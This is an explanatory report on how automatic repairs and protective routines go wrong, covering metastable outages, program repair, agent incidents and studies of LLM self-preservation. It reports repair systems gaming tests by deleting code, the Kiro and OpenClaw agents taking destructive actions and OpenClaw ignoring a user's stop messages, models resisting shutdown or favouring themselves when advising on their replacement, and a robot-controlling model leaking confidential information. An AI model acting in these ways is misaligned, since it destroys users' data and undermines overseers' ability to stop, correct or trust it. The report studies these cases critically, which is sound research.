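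A repair routine also kept some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, offline for much longer. The routine replaces a machine if its login credentials expire without renewal. During the outage it tried to replace machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones, and groups of machines waiting for a replacement could not answer queries. The last group came back at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored.

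### Metastable failure

The lease managers stayed stuck for about three hours after DynamoDB came back. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for failures of this kind. In a metastable failure, a system stays down after the original cause has gone because its own behaviour keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

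Take a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a client program gets no answer in time, it tries again, up to three times. Now suppose a fault halves the service's capacity for a minute. Requests pile up in a queue, and soon the wait is longer than the clients' time limit. Each of the 800 requests can now produce four attempts, so the total load rises to

800 × 4 = 3,200 attempts a second.

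When the fault ends, the service can again answer 1,000 attempts a second, which would be enough for 800 customers if each answer reached a client that was still waiting. But the service works through its queue in order, and clients have already given up on the attempts at the front. In the worst case, every answer arrives too late, so all the clients keep retrying and the queue never shrinks.

Cutting demand to 400 may not help, because 400 × 4 is 1,600, still more than the service can handle. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, proved that recovery is certain if demand is below the normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification of the load and of any loss of capacity. Here only the load is amplified, so the threshold is

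1,000 / 4 = 250 requests a second.

When demand is below 250 requests a second, even four attempts per request add up to fewer than 1,000 attempts a second. The queue shrinks, answers arrive in time and the retries stop. Demand can then return to 800. In the worst case, the operators have to turn away more than two-thirds of their customers for a while, even though the service can normally handle all of them.

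Huang and colleagues deliberately caused this failure in a MongoDB database running on three machines. Their client program waited 3 seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They briefly took processing power away from the main machine, then restored it.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
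| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

One extra second, or two more percentage points, turned a brief slowdown into a failure that was still going when the 500-second run ended. In the failed run, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. With four retries, the formula's worst case was five times the load, but the load on this database only roughly tripled.

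Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports. Including one case from inside Twitter, they described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of these failures. They classed at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade as metastable. We can't tell from these numbers how common metastable failures are, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and some of the reports were too vague to classify with confidence.

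In the Twitter case, routine maintenance kept the system down. The maintenance was garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that a program no longer needs. During a test at peak load, requests queued up, which left more data in memory for the garbage collector to examine. This took processing time away from the requests, so the queue grew. The operators reduced the load twice, the second time to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak. The share of successful requests continued to fall, and the service recovered only when they restarted it.

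Some metastable failures don't look like overload. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an incident on a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. They locate the underlying fault in how the parts interact. Each part reacts to a disturbance by trying to steady itself, which disturbs another part. The clients and the service in the example both do this, since clients resend unanswered requests and the service answers every request in its backlog in order.

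### Limiting retries

The simplest precaution is to allow fewer retries, but retries exist for a good reason. Suppose that 1% of attempts fail at random on an ordinary day. With demand at 800 requests a second and a capacity of 1,000, the choice looks like this:

| Retries allowed | Worst-case load per second | Recovery certain if demand is below | Requests that fail on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
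| 0 | 800 | 1,000 | 8 every second |
| 1 | 1,600 | 500 | 1 every 12.5 seconds |
| 2 | 2,400 | 333 | 1 every 21 minutes |
| 3 | 3,200 | 250 | 1 every 35 hours |

Each retry makes ordinary failures a hundred times rarer. But even one retry leaves this service exposed to metastable failure, because its demand of 800 a second is above the threshold of 500. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that capping the number of retries doesn't eliminate this kind of failure. To raise the threshold above 800 with one retry, the operators would need a capacity of more than 1,600 a second, twice their normal demand. Most operators don't buy that much, and Huang and colleagues point out that they knowingly run their systems in the vulnerable range because it is much more efficient.

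A longer time limit on each attempt also helps, because fewer answers arrive too late. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a web service withstood larger shocks with a 2-second limit than with a 1-second limit. However, a longer limit means clients take longer to notice a real failure.

### Waiting longer between attempts

Clients can also use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, then 4. This matters most when clients never give up. Suppose the service stops answering and 800 new requests still arrive each second. If every client retries once a second, the load after a minute is 61 × 800 = 48,800 attempts a second. If the wait doubles after each failure, a client makes only six attempts in its first minute, at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds, and the load is 6 × 800 = 4,800 attempts a second.

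Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Clients retried every four steps until they got an answer. After a long enough surge in demand, the backlog kept growing even when demand returned to normal. Exponential backoff eliminated the failure.

Backoff helps less when clients stop after three retries. If the outage lasts, each request still produces four attempts, so the load reaches 3,200 after 7 seconds instead of the 3 seconds it would take with retries one second apart. Those extra seconds can be enough if the original fault is short, as the MongoDB runs suggest.

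Waiting longer between retries can also delay a client's return to service. If the service recovers just after a client's attempt at 31 seconds, the client doesn't try again until 63 seconds, so it waits about as long again as the outage lasted. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer a server that answers new requests before retries. They argue that this can prevent the failure without the added delay, though the server has to keep separate queues.

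A service can also refuse work when its queue gets too long. Amazon plans to limit incoming work according to queue size in the system that distributes network settings. Customers get an error immediately when the service refuses their requests. During the October outage, the engineers' temporary limits caused many requests for new virtual machines to fail, even after the leases were back.

### Capping automatic removal

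AWS also announced a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause it to take a zone out of service. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and demand is 800. If faulty checks remove three healthy servers, the other seven can handle only 700. Those seven slow down and start to fail checks, so the software removes them too. A cap of two removals would leave eight servers, just enough to meet demand.

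The same cap does harm when the checks are right. Suppose four servers really break on a quiet night, when demand is 400 requests a second. Without a cap, the software removes all four, and the other six easily handle the traffic. With the cap, two broken servers stay in service and receive a quarter of the requests, so 100 requests fail every second. A cap tied to demand would avoid this. Four working servers are enough for that night's traffic, so the software could safely remove up to six.

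## When does a repair goal destroy what it was meant to repair?

An automatic repair routine usually stops when the error no longer appears, but an error can disappear without being fixed. A load balancer that kept removing servers until no health check failed could remove all of them, because there would be no failed checks once there were no servers left to check.

The mistyped figure in the delivery robot's frost table made the robot turn back with 45% of its charge left. Suppose each early return produces an error message, and a repair program has the goal of stopping the messages. The program could correct the figure. It could also delete the frost table, so that the robot uses its summer table and may overestimate a cold battery. Or it could delete the 20% rule, so that the robot never turns back, or delete the code that reports early returns. All four changes stop the messages, but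 only the first repairs the robot. A program that chose one of the others would still have done what it was told, so the failure would be a specification fault.

### Repair by deletion

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how GenProg, a system that repairs programs through simulated evolution, destroyed a sorting program it was meant to fix. GenProg produces many altered versions of a faulty program and favours those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another case, GenProg got around a limit on processor time by producing programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

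Also testing that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out the empty list. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, but they had to see each loophole before they could close it. People write tests with human programmers in mind, who would hardly think of returning an empty list.

GenProg's published results listed repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches (changes to a program's code) from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They also built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality, such as by deleting a block of code or making a function return early.

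| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 | – |
| Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Passing patches that amount to a single deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | All, by design |

The large drop between the first two rows came from the test scripts. Some checked only that the program ended with the code for a normal finish and ignored its output. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the tests for the programming language PHP used the patched PHP interpreter to help judge its own repair.

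The specification fault caused the drop between the second and third rows. Most of the defects had only one failing test, and the other tests barely exercised the code involved. Deleting that code made the failing test pass without breaking anything else the tests covered. Qi and colleagues found that some of these passing patches had removed critical checks and opened new security holes.

Better tests lead to correct repairs only if the system can also find a correct patch. Suppose its candidates include one correct patch and 200 wrong ones that pass every test. If it tries them in random order and stops at the first that passes, its chance of a correct repair is 1 in 201. Extra tests that catch 99% of the wrong patches leave two, and the chance rises to 1 in 3. If none of the candidates is correct, the same tests only make the system more likely to return nothing. When Qi and colleagues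 reran GenProg's failed cases with corrected scripts and stronger tests, it produced no patches. That was still an improvement, because a program with a known defect is usually safer than one with a hidden vulnerability.

### Repairs by language models

Language models now write most of the patches that researchers study, and the usual benchmark is SWE-bench. It gives a system a description of a problem and a copy of the project's code, then runs tests on the patch. These systems can write new logic, whereas GenProg mostly removed it, but a patch still counts as a success if it passes the tests.

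In an early count of 251 patches that SWE-Agent, a coding agent, produced with GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but passed the benchmark's tests, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). A later study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that some wrong patches passed because the benchmark skipped test files that the original developers had not modified. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) gives that study's figures for three newer systems. Running all the available tests showed that, on average, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. A tool that searches for inputs on which two patches behave differently found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own fix.

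A patch that differs from the developers' fix may still be correct, since a problem can have several good solutions. Stronger tests can also wrongly reject such a patch if they demand details that only the developers' version has. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that tries to avoid this. It first finds code that the patch affects but the tests miss, and generates tests for it that don't depend on peculiarities of the developers' fix. It then writes plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. Wu and colleagues report an audit in which stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. They warn that some rejected patches may be valid, so the true share of wrong patches could be lower.

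METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. They rejected patches for poor style as well as broken functions, so half is far too high an estimate of the share that were wrong. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

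Patches that pass their tests are much more trustworthy than they were in 2015. GenProg produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 defects on which it passed the tests, while in the newer audits between 8% and 20% of passing patches were wrong. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison. The newer rates also cover mistakes of every kind, and patches based on a misunderstanding of the problem are probably more common than patches that delete a function.

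A coding agent can also write its own tests and revise its patch until they pass. Wu and colleagues point out that these tests may be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. If the agent thinks the delivery robot should turn back at 45%, it will write a test that checks for 45%, and the faulty robot will pass. Wu and colleagues recommend hiding some tests from the agent until it has chosen its final patch.

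### The Kiro outage

Outside benchmarks, companies also let agents repair systems that customers are using, where a wrong patch can do harm. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". This interruption was separate from the large AWS outage in October 2025.

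Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, the company said there was one outage, not the two or more in the report, and that it affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told CRN that the "brief event" was user error and "not AI" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

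The two accounts can both be true, because the permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment and the report describes why it chose to. Deleting and recreating an environment is a restart on a larger scale, and it can be the quickest repair on a test system that nobody is using. If Kiro's goal was only to resolve the issue, and not also to keep the service running meanwhile, then the goal was at fault too. Outsiders can't check this, because Amazon has not published its internal review or the instructions Kiro received. Correct permissions would have prevented the outage either way, so incorrect permissions are the cause best supported by the public evidence.

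### Losing an instruction to save memory

Language-model agents also have to maintain themselves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task fills it with instructions, documents and the results of earlier steps. Before the window overflows, the software around the model replaces the original text with a summary of the work so far, which is called context compaction. In the terms used here, compaction is a protective response triggered by the length of the text. It keeps a long task from running out of memory, much as Spirit did on its 18th day, but it also deletes the user's instructions along with the rest of the original text.

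In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost emails this way. She had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In posts that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she explained that this had worked on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails. She sent it several messages within about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued until she ran to the computer. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

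Yue's instruction was clear, so her stated objective was not at fault. By her account, the software lost the instruction during compaction, and the permissions then let the agent delete emails without her approval. But compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent after it started deleting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also told another user she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one.

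Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around her case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction not to act until told. The software compacted the text once, at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They ran the agent to that point 20 times, then continued each run five times with a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

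Of the 100 continuations, 25 started from a summary that still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. This is strong evidence that the lost instruction was the main cause, although the 100 continuations share 20 summaries and so provide less evidence than 100 separate trials would. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the cases of deletion from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

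Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models break a rule because they lose it or because the text is long. Chen gave each of seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. The models never broke the rule when they could see the whole history, but they broke it 30% of the time after the history was compacted into a summary. The rate ranged from zero for one model to 59% for two others. GLM-5.1 still obeyed the rule when the text was long but uncompacted. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen cut the rule out of the summary, and in none when Chen put it back.

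Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 14 of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in only 2 of 15 when GLM-5.1 had written them. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 also raised the rate of rule-breaking from 7% to 28%. Chen set tight limits on purpose, so agents with longer summaries should break rules less often than the headline figure.

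### Why prohibitions go first

A summary written to keep a task moving is more likely to keep the next step, such as "Delete old newsletters", than a limit on how to take it, such as "Wait for my approval". Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Of the 269 instructions users gave, 81% survived the first summary that followed them. That summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone.

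Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, and on average only 17% of instructions survived. They mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and placed each instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. In real sessions, people tend to repeat themselves and agents restate their instructions. The 81% is therefore probably closer to what a user of a good coding agent would see at one compaction, but a long task can have dozens of compactions.

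Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating through such tasks, in which agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. On average, 0.9 of the rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule could not be recovered. If each remaining rule had faced the same 31% chance of being lost at every compaction as at the first, an average of 2.9 would have been missing after the tenth. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

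The model was correctly instructed to keep the user's constraints in its summary, so dropping them was an implementation fault, at least in this experiment. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss this loss. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, earlier compaction hardly changed the task scores, since an agent can reread its own files to see what it has built. Salle and colleagues don't claim that losing the rules made the agents cheat, and in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

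### Protecting the instruction

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the text that gets summarised. Chen found no increase in rule-breaking when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions and which the software preserved through compaction. When the same rule was in an ordinary user message, rule-breaking rose by 50 percentage points. But users give many instructions mid-task, as Yue did. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, and agents then followed them about 95% of the time in a multiple-choice test.

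For an action that can't be undone, 95% is too low, and the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show that an agent can be reminded of a rule and still break it. The delete tool in that experiment required no approval. A check inside the tool, like the one that vetted requests on the museum robot Rackham, would have blocked all 30 of the original deletions whatever the summary contained. Such a check would also cover repairs like Kiro's. It has to be selective, though, because an agent that asks a person about every step can create a queue of requests like the one from Waymo's cars during the power cut. Making the action reversible avoids some of those requests. The experiment's delete tool only moved emails to the trash, so a user could have recovered them.

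## Do language-model agents put their own survival before the task?

A language-model agent may have picked up a survival goal in training even if its instructions contain none. The most direct test is to give it a task it can do only by risking its own existence. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did this in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Every move used energy, and an agent died when its energy ran out. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agent to stay alive.

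### Treasure behind poison

Masumori and Ikegami told each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, the prompt added that the agent had to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison. In the control version, the path was safe. They tested eight models, the newest from May 2025. They don't give the number of runs, but every percentage they report is a multiple of one-sixth, which is consistent with six runs of each model in each version.

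| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison | Average progress north, safe path | Average progress north, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
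| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 13.8 | 6.2 |

If there were six runs in each cell, the agents complied in 45 of 48 runs on the safe path and 31 of 48 with poison. Most of the drop comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which each fell from six compliant runs to two. GPT-4o-mini's results differ by only one run between the two conditions, and it often failed even on the safe path. The three models that always complied may be less reliable than they look, since six successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, as with TOMS-EP's safe mode.

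Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some agents put survival before the task, but the last column of the table makes this less certain. They don't define compliance, and even the agents that always complied got only about half as far as they did on the safe path. The poison probably killed them on the way. If so, they brought back no more treasure than the agents that turned back. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to avoid the poison if it believed the warning.

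A second measure has the same weakness. The researchers counted sideways and backward moves near the poison as hesitation, and GPT-4o averaged 11 such moves when there was poison and none when there wasn't. But the agent could see only two squares in each direction, and it would make the same moves if it were looking for a way round the poison. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure first and die afterwards, so that turning back would hurt its performance on the task.

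In another experiment, two agents with no task began side by side with little energy and no food anywhere, and either could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, it attacked in 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the runs with or without that sentence. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away.

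Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop in GPT-4o's aggression when it was only playing a game points to a real survival instinct. But the model may just continue whatever kind of story the prompt begins, which would explain the drop at least as well. Their standard prompt also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which makes a story about a creature in danger more likely.

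They also warn that the problem may grow because larger models were more aggressive. In the treasure test, however, the larger models put the task first more often. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always went ahead, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly turned back.

### A robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner, a tray and a charging dock. The model chose actions such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photograph, sending a message or docking. Six models each attempted six tasks, five times per task. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

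| Task | Best model on this task | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

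The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40% across all six tasks, and people scored 95%. The failures mostly concerned maps, images and people, not the robot's own safety. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take it. The user had told the robot to deliver the butter and then go back to charge, and the model apparently treated its own announcement as the end of the delivery, so the early return probably doesn't show that it put charging before the task.

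The models were also poor at protecting the robot. They drove it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge.

The best-known run took place during early development, outside the scored trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in control and had been told to redock, but the battery was low and the dock malfunctioned. After each of the first two failures, the model reported the error and the battery level, 19%, and suggested that a person check the dock. The next message only repeated the instruction. After more than 20 rounds, the model was producing pages of jokes about an existential crisis, including a musical about docking.

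This run can't show a model choosing survival over its task, because recharging was the task. It is more like the restart loops and unlimited retries described earlier. The software kept requesting an action that could not succeed, and nothing stopped it after a set number of failures or passed the request for help to a person. The model made jokes when it could have sent useful reports about the dock, but it did not neglect a delivery. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

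The incident led the researchers to run a deliberate test. They made a model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information from an office laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 would not share a picture but described where the open laptop was. The researchers don't report what either model did with a full battery, so the low battery may have made no difference.

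### Judging a replacement from both sides

A model that advises a company on software may one day have to advise on its own replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict of interest in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares two AI systems on three to five standard benchmarks. The new system's average score is higher by up to 5 percentage points.

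Each model is asked twice in every scenario whether a company should keep its current system or replace it. The model is told the first time that it is the current system, and the second time that it is the proposed replacement. The scores are the same both times. Keeping the old system can be sensible if the gain is too small to justify switching, but the right answer doesn't depend on which system is giving the advice. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when told it is that system, and replacing it when told it is the new one.

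The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. For five of them, the full results were as follows.

| Model | Favours itself, both times | Replace the old system, both times | Keep the old system, both times | Favours the other, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 22.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 22.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
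| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 63.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 66.3% | 6.3% | 23.7% |

Qwen3-30B Thinking's self-preservation rate of 33% doesn't reflect random choice, although it is close to the 25% that tossing a coin each time would produce in every column. A model that chose by coin toss would favour the other system as often as itself, but Qwen3-30B Thinking favoured the other system in only 1% of scenarios, as the last column shows.

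Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate, but it was not neutral, since it advised against itself in both roles in almost a quarter of scenarios. In another experiment, which used published benchmark results, it agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the model. A company that followed such advice could replace a good system with a worse one.

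Each model also judged the two systems as an outsider. Qwen3-30B Instruct's choices matched its outside judgement in about 86% of scenarios when it was the proposed replacement, but in only 32% when it was the system in use. This suggests that most of its bias came from resisting replacement. The results for gpt-oss-20b are harder to interpret when the gain from switching was small, because it then often preferred the system in use even as an outsider.

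Reasoning before answering reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 86% without reasoning to 42% with it. Changes to the prompt also reduced it. When the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate for Qwen3-30B Thinking fell from 33% to 17%. An instruction to accept replacement cut that model's rate to 3% and the rate for Qwen3-30B Instruct from 77% to 32%.

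These results show that many models give different advice in different roles, but not why. In one example, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four benchmarks, then continued, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." Nobody had mentioned such costs. Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, a term they define by behaviour, without implying any inner experience. But a debater preparing an assigned side would also look for arguments this way. Asking a model to speak for another system that faces replacement would help to distinguish self-preservation from arguing an assigned side, but none of the three roles in the test does that.

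A simple drive to stay in service doesn't explain the experiment with published results well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although either would have replaced it. The researchers can't tell whether this preference for a successor from the same company comes from what the model learned about product families or from deliberate tuning.

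### Survival, the task or unclear instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfere with a shutdown when a task is unfinished, sometimes even when explicitly told not to. These models may have a survival goal, or they may give too much weight to finishing the task and resist shutdown only because they must keep running to finish it. The behavior may also result from conflicting instructions with no stated order of priority.

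These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | Survival goal | Overweighted task | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task would destroy the agent | Turns back | Goes ahead | Depends on the wording |
| Shutdown comes before the task is finished | Resists | Resists | Depends on the wording |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resists | Allows it | Allows it |
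| The prompt says that shutdown takes priority | Still resists at times | Still resists at times | Allows it |

If an agent resists shutdown before it has finished a task, we can't tell from that alone whether it has a survival goal or gives too much weight to finishing the task. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself, which makes the two especially easy to confuse.

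*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short Google DeepMind investigation, argues that unclear instructions led Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist shutdown. From the model's reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, checked this on OpenAI's o4-mini, which resisted in about 15 of 100 runs without the clarification and in none of 100 with it.

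That is strong evidence that clear priorities help, but weaker evidence about what caused the resistance. Unclear instructions explain why the model had a choice to make, but not why it chose to carry on working. Google DeepMind's description of the model's reasoning suggests that it did so to finish the task. The zero resistance in the final runs doesn't rule out a mild survival goal, because such a goal could also have given way to a clear instruction. The third row of the table would be more informative, because only a survival goal predicts resistance once the work is done.

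Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both the shutdown investigation and the treasure test. It resisted shutdown in order to finish a task, and it walked into the poison every time its task required it. This behaviour fits a model that gives its task too much weight better than one with a survival goal, which would have avoided the poison. The comparison is rough, because the treasure test had perhaps six runs and used a preview version of the model. That version also attacked another agent in half of the starvation runs, where it had no task. The model may put its survival first only when it has no task.

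GPT-4o's behavior is harder to explain through the task alone, because it usually turned back from the poison. Either a survival goal or a sensible reading of the warning would explain that. Unclear instructions could too, since the prompt didn't specify whether the treasure was worth losing an agent.

The role-swap results need another explanation, because replacing the model would not interrupt a job. Unclear instructions explain part of the bias, since telling the models to accept replacement reduced it sharply. But they don't easily explain the 32% that remained in Qwen3-30B Instruct, which could reflect a survival goal or a tendency to keep arguing for its assigned side.

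Models could also appear to preserve themselves because they imitate people. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers thought the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. A goal of keeping itself running would not alone lead a model to protect another. If models do imitate people in this way, some apparent self-preservation may also be imitation.

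*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) studies a small model that chooses between letting a process run and stopping it. Davaripour calls a preference for letting it run "self-preservation-like", but states that this preference does not demonstrate a motive or a goal.

### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of behaviour that could make AI systems hard to control. The review rates self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models have this property.

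The rating is based on two studies. Three reviewers judged whether each study really measured self-preservation, whether it covered all aspects of self-preservation, and whether its results would carry over to real use. Both studies received the middle grade, "proceed with caution", on all three questions. The rating would fall to "speculative" under stricter grading and stay the same under more lenient grading.

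The first study put 16 models into crises where they faced shutdown and only a harmful act would preserve their goal. A model that chose that act may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also justified their actions by their value to the organisation, not by their own interest. The second study mostly concerned one family of models, and the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Uuk and colleagues conclude that neither study rules out role-playing or plain instruction-following. Neither study tested for less visible forms of self-preservation, such as a model hiding what it can do.

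The review, whose search for studies ended in August 2025, assesses neither the treasure test nor the role-swap test, but its criticisms partly apply to both. The treasure prompt contains a warning of death and leaves the agent few options except to go forward or fail. The role-swap test has no staged crisis and varies its wording across 1,000 scenarios, but it still forces a choice between keeping and replacing a system.

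Uuk and colleagues mostly question how well the studies measured self-preservation, and these doubts don't show that models lack it. They also point out that they favoured influential studies, which probably over-represents striking positive results, and that the evidence was still weak.

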